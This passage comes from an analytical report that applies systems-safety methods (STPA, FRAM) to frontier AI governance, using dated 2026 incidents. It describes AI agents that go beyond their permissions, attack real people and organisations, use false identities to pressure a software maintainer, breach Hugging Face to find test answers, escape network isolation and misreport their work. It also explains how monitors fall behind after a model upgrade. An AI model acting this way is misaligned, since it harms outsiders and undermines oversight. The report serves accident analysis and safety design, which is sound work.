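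Carlucci and colleagues caution that the missing owners may exist inside the companies without being publicly identified, and that their findings concern published governance, not internal practice. An episode that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 supports that caution. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after the model posted benchmark results online against instructions, among other incidents. The company later improved its safeguards and redeployed the model internally. Somebody at OpenAI could therefore restrict a model in use, but outsiders do not know who made the decision, what evidence was enough to trigger it, or whether anybody had a duty to make it. OpenAI had no legal obligation to act, and a company that restricts one model voluntarily can decline to restrict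 another.

### When the model changes and its safeguards do not

Leaders who consider only the model can miss a hazard even when the approval is otherwise well run. In the FRAM part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues treat the company as a set of interdependent activities, including the agent's coding and the monitoring that engineers have tuned to the current agent's behaviour. When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors stay calibrated to the old behaviour. The team calls this a model swap discontinuity and links it to H-4 and to H-5, the hazard of giving the agent work beyond its tested abilities.

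The gap opens at once, whereas the gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues also describe develops over weeks and months as permissions accumulate and alert rules loosen. A company that checks its safeguards every quarter might catch slow drift in time and still run a new model for weeks under monitors built for its predecessor. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that this could happen if staff receive the new model before full testing is over, or before engineers have built suitable monitors for it.

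Each decision can look right on its own. Evaluators may finish their tests, the results may be good, and leadership may approve exactly the version they tested, without anybody asking whether the monitors still work. STPA could have produced the same finding as an unsafe control action, that leadership approves an upgrade before engineers have recalibrated the monitors. This is similar to the out-of-order approval in the table. The team could not have found it with their STPA diagram because nobody in that diagram upgrades the model, so FRAM's advantage here is partly due to the choice of controllers.

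The paper supports the finding with an argument about how the activities connect. It has no measurements of how long monitors lag behind an upgrade or how much they miss. FRAM is meant for people who can watch work as it is done, but this team had only public descriptions of how companies intend to do it. A similar case occurred at a government testing body a few weeks later.

### Evaluators as controllers of their own tests

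The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its findings are feedback for a developer's decision to release a model, but within its own tests AISI is a controller because it decides what an agent can access, which safeguards stay on, who monitors the run, and when the run ends.

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents attempt cybersecurity challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models a total of 122 times. It deliberately left internet access on because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which would have hidden what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17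 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

In STPA's form, the main unsafe control action would be that AISI gives an agent open internet access while the agent's cyber safeguards are off and nobody is monitoring the run as it happens. In the loss scenario, which comes from AISI's own account, AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Leaders who rely on tests of an earlier version make the same error of keeping a decision that was sound before the model changed, and a company that upgrades a model but keeps its old monitors makes a very similar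 one.

Feedback was also slow. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of the 28th, through general monitoring not designed for the test. The team then stopped every run within an hour.

Keeping the internet off could also have been unsafe, because an agent without its usual tools may fail a task that it could complete for a real attacker, and the developer's leaders would then be wrongly reassured. A workable constraint has to allow realistic tests while limiting what the agent can reach. AISI's changes after the incident are consistent with this. Staff must now justify internet access each time, whereas it used to be the default in these tests. AISI is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.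 In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that its task could not be solved that way, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Another possible constraint is to tell the agent explicitly what is off limits, which AISI had not done in July. Its later work suggests that instructions alone may not be enough. On 23 October AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often agreed that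 an attack would be harmful.

Anthropic ran its own replays. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These experiments do not rule out a benefit from clear instructions, because telling a model that its target is real is different from forbidding the attack. The difference between models matters more for test designers, because a setup that is tolerable with one model can be dangerous with the next, even when both come from the same company.

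Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's openness but asks why it was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had breached another company, Hugging Face. For an analyst, this is a question about feedback between organisations. Either the warning did not reach the people in charge of the test or it did not change how they assessed the risk, and the two explanations require different fixes.

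Other evaluators lost control of tests through a simpler error, wrongly believing that the model was offline. In September Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity tests that a single evaluation partner had built. The partner's setup told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI, by contrast, knew that its agents were online but misjudged what they would do there. An automatic network check before each run would have prevented the partner's error but not AISI's, because AISI's network was working as planned.

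### OpenAI's decisions in late 2026

OpenAI withheld approval for the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been aiming to launch in October, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In internal tests, the model pursued tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. It was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting limits and finishing difficult work, since a model that stays strictly within its limits may give up too easily.

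The results reached the decision-makers before the launch, and they acted on them. The approval step worked as it is supposed to, even though the company had a commercial reason to go ahead. Jain's published remarks give no figure for the threshold the model missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed narrowly or badly, or whether the same threshold would stop the next model.

In the first row of the table, the decision to withhold the newer model left GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September, in service. The newer model was worse on the faults that led to the decision, so withholding it did not deprive users of a fix. But on 28 September, when the older model was already public, AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, in simulation, more often than earlier OpenAI models. An analyst would want to find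 out whether OpenAI knew of this result when it approved the release, since the publication date does not settle this. If OpenAI did not know, leadership approved the release too early. If it did, the question is whether the safeguards covered what AISI had found.

A decision against public release also leaves open whether the model will be used internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe in both settings but sets an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and that most of the recent incidents with its agents had come from internal evaluations rather than customer use. Internal use and public release are separate approvals, and the stricter standard applies to public release, where fewer of those incidents occurred.

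OpenAI has been moving its checks earlier in a model's life. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. The company presented full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it had not yet achieved.

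OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out protections for three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it monitors them closely and tests their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that teams must supply stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that OpenAI accepts this will slow its releases. It also reports that on 20 September a model in training got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This was the second time within months that it had used a power to pause, which the published documents do not assign to anyone.

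Software enforces part of the new scheme. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room. Every research job must register with Control Room before it can obtain output from a model, and any job in which a model works as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case. If Control Room goes down, no job receives output. This is stronger than a written rule because a researcher in a hurry cannot skip registration.

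The link guarantees that a safety case exists, but not that it is adequate. A model improves during training, so a case that was sound at the start of a run may describe a weaker model than the one that exists a month later. The requirement for evidence throughout training should help if someone is responsible for reopening the case when the evidence changes. Each new checkpoint is also a new control action. An analysis could check the decisions to start a training run, continue it, open a model to staff and release it to the public against the four types of unsafe control action. If leaders approve a case too early in training, it can lead to errors in every later decision.

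### What current rules allow before evaluations are complete

Public rules treat early deployment differently depending on who will use the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In STPA's terms, the group supplies feedback and leadership is the controller.

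By itself, the rule on "High" models leaves a gap that the table's fourth row is meant to cover. The rule applies once a model has reached a threshold, which the company learns by evaluating the model, so leaders may have no finding to trigger it while tests are still running. A constraint on timing closes the gap because it applies whatever the tests eventually find.

OpenAI's rules are also spread over two documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the European Union's AI Act and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on legal thresholds of computing power. The two may also define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone writing down the conditions for an approval at OpenAI has to read both, and the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August.

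Controls on internal use are looser. The composite developer in the study by Carlucci and colleagues expressly allows temporary deployment before a full audit, and American state law does not forbid it. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, have nearly identical wording on this point. Both require a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither law sets a minimum standard for that review, so a company could comply by describing a process in which staff start using a model while evaluators are still testing it.

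Restrictions on who may use a model have a better recent record. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Kumari reports that in June the US government placed export controls on its successor, Mythos 5, and on a second model, Fable 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to both. When the government lifted the controls, Fable 5 was cleared for wider release, but Mythos 5 went back only to a limited group of approved American organisations and was still restricted in October. Anthropic treated lifting its own restriction as a separate decision. A company that lifted its restriction just because the government had lifted the controls might have done so too soon.

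Better feedback for release decisions may come from outside the company. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, including unfinished versions of models, training data, source code and access to monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so its findings could arrive while the company can still change the model. The agreements as ITPro describes them provide for access and published reports but not a veto, so OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether to release a model that the evaluators say is not ready.

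## Unsafe control actions after deployment: late halts and poor incident feedback

Once people are using a model, the developer's main emergency power is to stop it. In their study of a coding agent inside a frontier developer, Carlucci and colleagues list several ways to misuse that power and trace each to possible causes. Many of the causes are organisational: slow approvals, awkward incentives, unclear duties and unanswered incident reports.

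### Twenty-two entries, none about duration

Sorted by type, the study's 22 unsafe control actions are spread over its seven control actions as follows:

| Control action | Controller | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a running copy of the agent | Engineer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Instruct the agent by chat | Engineer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
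| Change the agent's permissions | Engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Stop a running copy of the agent | Oversight staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | Oversight staff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Write code | Agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Run commands | Agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

Five of the eight timing entries are about acting too late and three about acting too early. Carlucci and colleagues leave the duration column blank throughout. That makes sense for stopping an agent, if stopping is a momentary act like pressing a button, but it is harder to justify for permissions or replaced output, which stay in force until somebody changes them back. Mylius treats a shutdown as lasting and includes an entry for keeping an agent off too long after an investigation has finished. Neither study has an entry for switching an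 agent back on too soon.

In the entry on late halts, the oversight staff stop the agent after it has produced dangerous or harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues link this entry to three hazards: excess permissions, unverified output and safeguards too weak for the model. They do not link it to H-6, the hazard that the agent acts faster than anybody can notice and step in, although H-6 is the obvious match. None of the four entries in which a person acts too late is linked to H-6. An analyst who searched the table for H-6 would find only two entries, both about the agent's own conduct.

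### How about 250 scenarios became 35 causes

Suppose an agent starts overwriting customer records at two in the morning and the oversight staff stop it at five. The fourth step of STPA asks how that could happen. Carlucci and colleagues used a version of the step that John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, published in 2024. It sorts the possible explanations by where in the control loop the trouble lies:

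- The staff had correct information and still acted late. They saw the damage at once, but the rules required a manager's approval.
- The staff acted late because their information was missing, wrong or delayed. The alert sat in a queue until half past four.
- The staff gave the order in time, but it did not get through. Another team had to carry it out, and nobody there answered.
- The order reached the agent in time, but the harm continued. Other automated systems had already copied the damaged records.

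The roughly 250 scenarios average about three for each of the 88 combinations of 22 unsafe control actions and four kinds of explanation. The team checked the scenarios and found them far too detailed for such a simple diagram, so it had a language model group them into general causes, which the team calls archetypes. The paper's text gives the number of archetypes as about 30, but its table lists 35: ten in which the controller has correct information, nine involving bad feedback, seven in which the order does not get through, and nine in which it arrives but does not have the expected effect.

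Each archetype represents about seven scenarios on average. The paper prints the archetypes but not the original scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether a group combines causes that need different remedies. Some of the links back to the unsafe control actions also look wrong. One archetype describes code that is safe alone but creates a weakness when combined with existing code, yet the table links it to the agent failing to write code at all. Another describes a halt delayed by having to pass through an intermediary, yet the table links it only to halts that never happen. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios are considered, and they present the archetypes as candidates.

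The table links four archetypes to oversight staff halting the agent too late and eleven to their failing to halt it. But the two cases look the same until someone stops the agent, and most causes of delay could lead to either.

### Why people wait

Procedural delay is the simplest organisational cause. Staff correctly see that they should stop the agent, but approval comes too late for stopping it to help. This can happen without anyone being careless. A rule that two managers must approve any shutdown may be a sensible way to prevent needless interruptions and may work well during office hours, but it can cause delays when the managers are off duty. The remedy is to decide beforehand when the person on duty may stop the agent without approval and explain afterwards.

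A second cause is what the paper calls incentive misalignment, where the controller knows the safe action but would be worse off for taking it. An engineer who stops an agent in the middle of a week-long experiment may have to justify the lost work to colleagues, but faces no consequences for waiting another hour if the agent turns out to be harmless. A company could promise not to penalise reasonable halts that prove unnecessary, and keep that promise even when a halt loses a lot of work. Better alerts would not help, because the engineer already knows what is happening.

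When controllers share responsibility, each can also assume that another is dealing with the problem and watch less closely. The engineer expects the security team to have seen the alert, while the security team expects the engineer, who knows the task, to judge whether the behaviour is normal. Adding a third team could make this worse. It helps more to assign each alert to one named person, who confirms that they have taken it on.

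Normalisation of deviance develops gradually, as staff repeatedly see something that worried them at first prove harmless. Their threshold for concern rises until they no longer respond to a real threat. If an agent has tried to open forbidden files forty times by mistake, the forty-first attempt looks like another mistake. Staff find this error hard to notice in themselves because they are learning from experience. A written threshold helps if changing it requires a deliberate decision by someone who has reviewed the earlier cases.

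When feedback is delayed, the necessary information exists but waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the person who can act. The delay is often in communication between people, though it can look like a technical fault. One team may have understood a problem for weeks without telling the team with the authority to stop the agent.

In a late shutdown scenario that Mylius describes in more detail, the safeguards team detects an AI agent trying to send confidential code out of the company, but delays the shutdown because of competitive or economic pressure to finish important research. Mylius gives four contributing causes: the company's research goals conflict with its security rules; the team wrongly believes it can let the agent finish under closer monitoring; security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist; and decision-makers underestimate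 the harm of a leak relative to the harm of a delay. The code leaks, and the company sets a precedent for overriding its own shutdown rule.

The unsafe control action behind this scenario is linked to 12 of the 18 hazards in Mylius's analysis, so a remedy would be valuable. Of the four causes, the lack of authority is the most useful to know about because a company can check for it in an afternoon, by asking whether the security staff on duty could stop its most important experiment if the experiment's leader objected. The other causes involve judgement and pressure, which are harder to inspect. Mylius reasoned about a hypothetical company, so the analysis shows how such a delay could happen but not how often it does.

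Halting too readily can also cause harm. In one of the 35 archetypes, a past failure makes a controller overreact. In another, a false alarm damages trust, so people are less willing to order or obey the next halt. Stopping an agent halfway through a series of changes can leave the system in a worse state than letting it finish. If a company responds to one late halt by telling everybody to stop agents at the first doubt, staff may start ignoring the instruction within a few months.

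### When several safeguards loosen together

Carlucci and colleagues also use FRAM, a method for examining ordinary variation in daily work, to describe how safeguards can weaken over weeks and months without any single decision looking wrong. Exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, and staff remove alert rules that have never caught a real problem. The rules for reviewing code stay the same while the amount of code grows, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade.

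These changes tend to go in the same direction because they come from the same pressures: the wish to get work done, fatigue from constant alerts, and growing trust in the agent. In the team's model, one set of policies also governs how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how staff review its code and how they monitor it, so if those policies drift, all four loosen at once. Rising use makes matters worse because the same few reviewers have more code and more sessions to cover.

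Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and that their misses are independent. All three then miss about one dangerous action in a thousand. If each loosens until it misses three in ten, and the misses stay independent, the combined figure rises to 27 in a thousand. But if they loosen in the same way and overlook the same actions, it can reach 300 in a thousand, because the second and third safeguards catch nothing that the first one misses. A company that checked each safeguard separately would see only that each miss rate had tripled, even though the combined rate could have risen 300-fold.

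With this drift, a reviewer may be as careful as ever and still be less likely to catch a problem, because the volume of work has doubled. This differs from normalisation of deviance, in which one controller becomes harder to alarm. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking a few operational figures over time, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They would publish only summaries and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. They had no such data, so they have not confirmed that safeguards at any developer are drifting in this way.

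### Reports that get no answer

A control loop is broken if no feedback arrives or if nobody is there to give the command. In the STECA part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues found two such breaks in how frontier developers describe their incident handling. They also found no named owner for the power to pause a model.

One break in incident feedback affects employees. The composite developer lets staff report worrying model behaviour through an internal chat platform or an anonymous channel, and an incident-response team decides how far to investigate. The public documents specify no channel for replying to the person who made the report. Suppose an engineer reports on Monday that an agent has edited files outside its task, and the team investigates and closes the case as harmless. On Thursday the engineer sees the agent do it again. An engineer who knew why the case was closed could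 point out that the explanation no longer fits. Without a reply, the engineer may assume that the team is still investigating or that reporting is pointless, and so not report the second incident. The team then loses information too. Anonymous staff could receive replies through a case number.

Answering everybody takes effort. According to the study, OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents led to about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or six to seven a day. But a short notice that a case is open, closed or merged with another would restore most of the missing feedback. The study also quotes Anthropic as saying that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models, which would mean that the people running those investigations lack feedback about their own work.

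Feedback can also break down between the developer and the state. California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers to report critical safety incidents, but this is one of the duties with no named owner in the public documents. If a company has not assigned it internally either, the legal deadline may pass while several departments each assume another is writing the report.

Both reporting deadlines start at discovery, which may come well after the incident itself. The section's text, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours from that discovery to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.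 The two deadlines can therefore start at different times for the same incident. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March and realised on 10 March that it posed such a risk, the urgent report would be due on 11 March and the ordinary report on 16 March.

Both reporting periods start at discovery, not at the incident itself. A company that notices an incident after two days must report it by day 17, and a company that takes 60 days to notice has until day 75. The section sets no deadline for discovery and does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer understands the problem on Monday and the legal department hears of it the following Monday, it is arguable which date starts the period. The law lets a developer amend its report later, so it does not need to wait for complete facts before reporting.

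The statute also lists what the state's reporting form must include: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not list the date of discovery or the time the developer took to stop the model. From those four items alone, the Office of Emergency Services could not check whether a report met the 15-day limit or whether the developer halted its model in time. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will give developers some feedback about one another's failures, though it will be anonymised and sometimes a year late.

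The requirement for regular reporting is even looser. Carlucci and colleagues describe the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use as quarterly, but under the provision, they are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Cal OES, the state emergency office, quotes the provision on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

### The delay calculation

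Whether a halt comes too late is a matter of arithmetic. Carlucci and colleagues come close to stating it in the constraint they derive from H-6, which requires the delay in detecting and intervening to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". That compares a length of time with a speed. What the constraint needs is two lengths of time:

time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

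Here, "attribute" means to work out which model or run is responsible. All times count from the start of the dangerous activity.

Suppose an agent starts copying confidential customer files to a place where outsiders can read them, which will take four hours. An alert reaches a person after 30 minutes, the review delay that OpenAI has reported for its coding agents. The other figures are invented. The person takes 45 minutes to find the responsible agent, a manager takes two hours to approve a halt, and stopping the agent takes 15 minutes. The agent therefore stops after 210 minutes, half an hour before it would have finished.

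On a Sunday the manager takes four hours to answer, which raises the total to 330 minutes and makes the halt 90 minutes late. A monitor that works twice as fast would save only 15 minutes. If the person on duty could order the halt within 10 minutes, the total would fall to 100 minutes. The company could also allow more time for the halt. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding back its output whenever oversight cannot keep pace. At half speed the agent would need eight hours, which leaves two and a half hours to spare even on a Sunday.

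Staff can also stop every agent first and identify the one at fault afterwards. This removes the time spent on attribution from the delay before the halt, but it interrupts the work of agents that were not at fault.

STPA assumes the worst case, so each of the four times should be the longest plausible and the time to harm the shortest plausible. Averages would understate the delays on Sundays. The time to harm also depends on which harm counts as the loss. If the loss is the exposure of even one customer's file, the agent in this example causes it within minutes and no human response could be fast enough, so the company would have to prevent the copying in advance.

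### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to break in. Both companies have published accounts of the incident, so the four delays can be estimated from real dates.

The published start dates differ. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including an earlier stage in which the agents used other parties' systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the compromise of Hugging Face itself ran from 11 to 13 July. The table counts from the first command the agents ran on Hugging Face's production servers.

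| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first command |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's production servers | 0 |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrative access across several groups of servers | under 13 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 46 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it | about 5 days |
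| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | about 6 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its internal systems | 188 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | 193.5 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | about 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | about 10 days |

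Attribution therefore came about a week after the last recorded action and about nine days after the first command. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's later account is consistent with that report.

If the harm is wide administrative access, the time to harm was under 13 hours, and OpenAI took more than 193 hours to begin a halt, about 15 times as long. By then, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion on its own. Even the alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI, which responders did not at first connect with Hugging Face.

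OpenAI decided and acted more quickly, and began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. At that pace, an alert at the first command on 11 July would have led to a halt at about 21:40 the same evening, before the agents gained their widest access. That halt would still have come too late to protect Hugging Face's credentials, because the agents had shared some of them among themselves about 11 hours before the first command. A halt also takes time to complete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

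Attribution was slow partly because the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had records of the stolen credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI had files its agents had left behind. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. Nobody connected the two sets of evidence until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files and asked about them.

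Hugging Face also had a delay to fix. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that the intruder moved through its systems "over a weekend" and that it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Warnings that did not lead to a halt

Counting the delay from 11 July favours OpenAI, because its staff had seen signs of trouble earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that the company missed and failed to act on several of them. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to similar activity, which they traced to the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop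 the run.

By then OpenAI had detected the activity and attributed it, but it decided to carry on. The agents' activity then overloaded the shared service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of the agents' message exchange and its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

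This feedback was delayed within the organisation. Information that one team had in May and another in June had not reached the people who needed it in July. Such delays also limit what faster detection can achieve. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. With a response as quick as the one on 19 July, that would have been early enough if whoever received the alert had chosen to stop the tests. However, the person on call in June received an alert and chose not to stop the tests.

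Several of OpenAI's planned changes address the decision itself. The company is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause or end an activity. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the people it alerts do not respond within a short time. This puts an upper limit on the decision time in the inequality.

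California's reporting deadlines did not apply. An official of the state emergency office testified at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the law had applied, and if discovery were dated to 20 July, when OpenAI made the link, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would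 address the time to detect an incident, which the current deadlines do not.

### Which entries the event matches

Three of the 22 entries fit the event fairly well: oversight staff did not stop an agent that was behaving dangerously (27 June), they stopped it too late, after the harm (19 July), and the agents ran commands that went beyond their task. Mylius's entry on a delayed shutdown also fits.

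The causes are less certain. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run in June. They may have grown used to agents misbehaving in tests, thought the decision belonged to somebody else, or misjudged the danger. Mylius's explanation, competitive pressure, is close to what California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in a lawsuit over the breach. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claim, and outsiders cannot tell from a late halt alone whether pressure or a mistake caused it.

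Other parts of the event match nothing in either list. The pause in testing ended too soon, on 7 July, which belongs in the column that Carlucci and colleagues left blank. Their constraints forbid restarting a model after a loss until the company has validated its safeguards, but their table has no corresponding unsafe control action. Their control action is also too narrow, because it stops only one running copy of an agent, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt tests across the whole company by agent or by type of test.

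Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026 and Mylius in 2025, so both lists predate the breach, but this is only limited evidence of foresight. "Stops the agent too late" will fit almost any accident that somebody eventually stopped, and an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a few suitable entries among 35 general causes. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues predicted that the breach would happen during a hacking test or harm another company, and neither ranked late halts above the other entries. Matching entries to a known event is closer to accident investigation, for which Leveson's accident model has a separate method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). A fairer test of foresight would take a dated list for a particular company, with the controller and circumstances specified, and count the entries that came true, the entries that did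 not, and the accidents missing from the list.

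## Unsafe control actions by deployers, users and regulators

After release, a developer shares control over what happens to its model with deployers, users and regulators. Researchers have published several analyses of deployers and users, mostly involving small tools, but very little on regulators.

### A text-to-image product, analysed twice

*Beyond the ML Model* contains the most detailed published list of unsafe control actions by people who integrate or use a generative model. In 2023 its six authors, from McGill University and Google Research, applied STPA and FMEA to text-to-image software. They interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed such models, and held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries. Shalaleh Rismani led the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on drafts. None of the authors had ten years' experience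 in safety engineering. The artists and engineers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis.

The team examined three stages separately:

| Stage | What happens | FMEA failure modes | Control actions analysed in STPA | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | engineers filter images and captions into a training set | 22 | 4 | 22 |
| Product integration | a company combines the model with one filter for prompts and another for finished images | 14 | 6 | 16 |
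| End use | a filmmaker makes storyboard images for a client | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | 13 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence. The team said its lists for the last two stages were incomplete, so the counts are not evidence of which method finds more.

The six losses covered creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Because these losses are so broad, a filter is unsafe if it blocks too many harmless prompts or if it lets harmful images through. A team that cared only about harmful images would have no reason to record the blocked prompts. The drawback is that STPA puts annoyances and serious harms in one list without ranking them.

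The table lists seven of the unsafe control actions to show their range. The "responsible ML team" in the table is the group that sets ethical and legal requirements for a machine-learning product.

| Controller | Control action | Type | Unsafe context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible ML team | set requirements for filtering the training data | too late | the requirements reach the product team late in the process |
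| Responsible ML team | set the threshold of the prompt filter | not given | the product still runs on old thresholds |
| Responsible ML team | design a new prompt filter | given | the filter blocks most prompts that users would want to enter |
| Product team | limit what the model can draw | given | the limits rule out images that users want |
| Client | give the filmmaker requirements, audience and goals | too late | the requirements arrive later than expected |
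| Filmmaker | enter prompts | not given | the product blocks the filmmaker's choice of words |
| Filmmaker | enter prompts | stopped too soon | the first few prompts did not produce the desired images |

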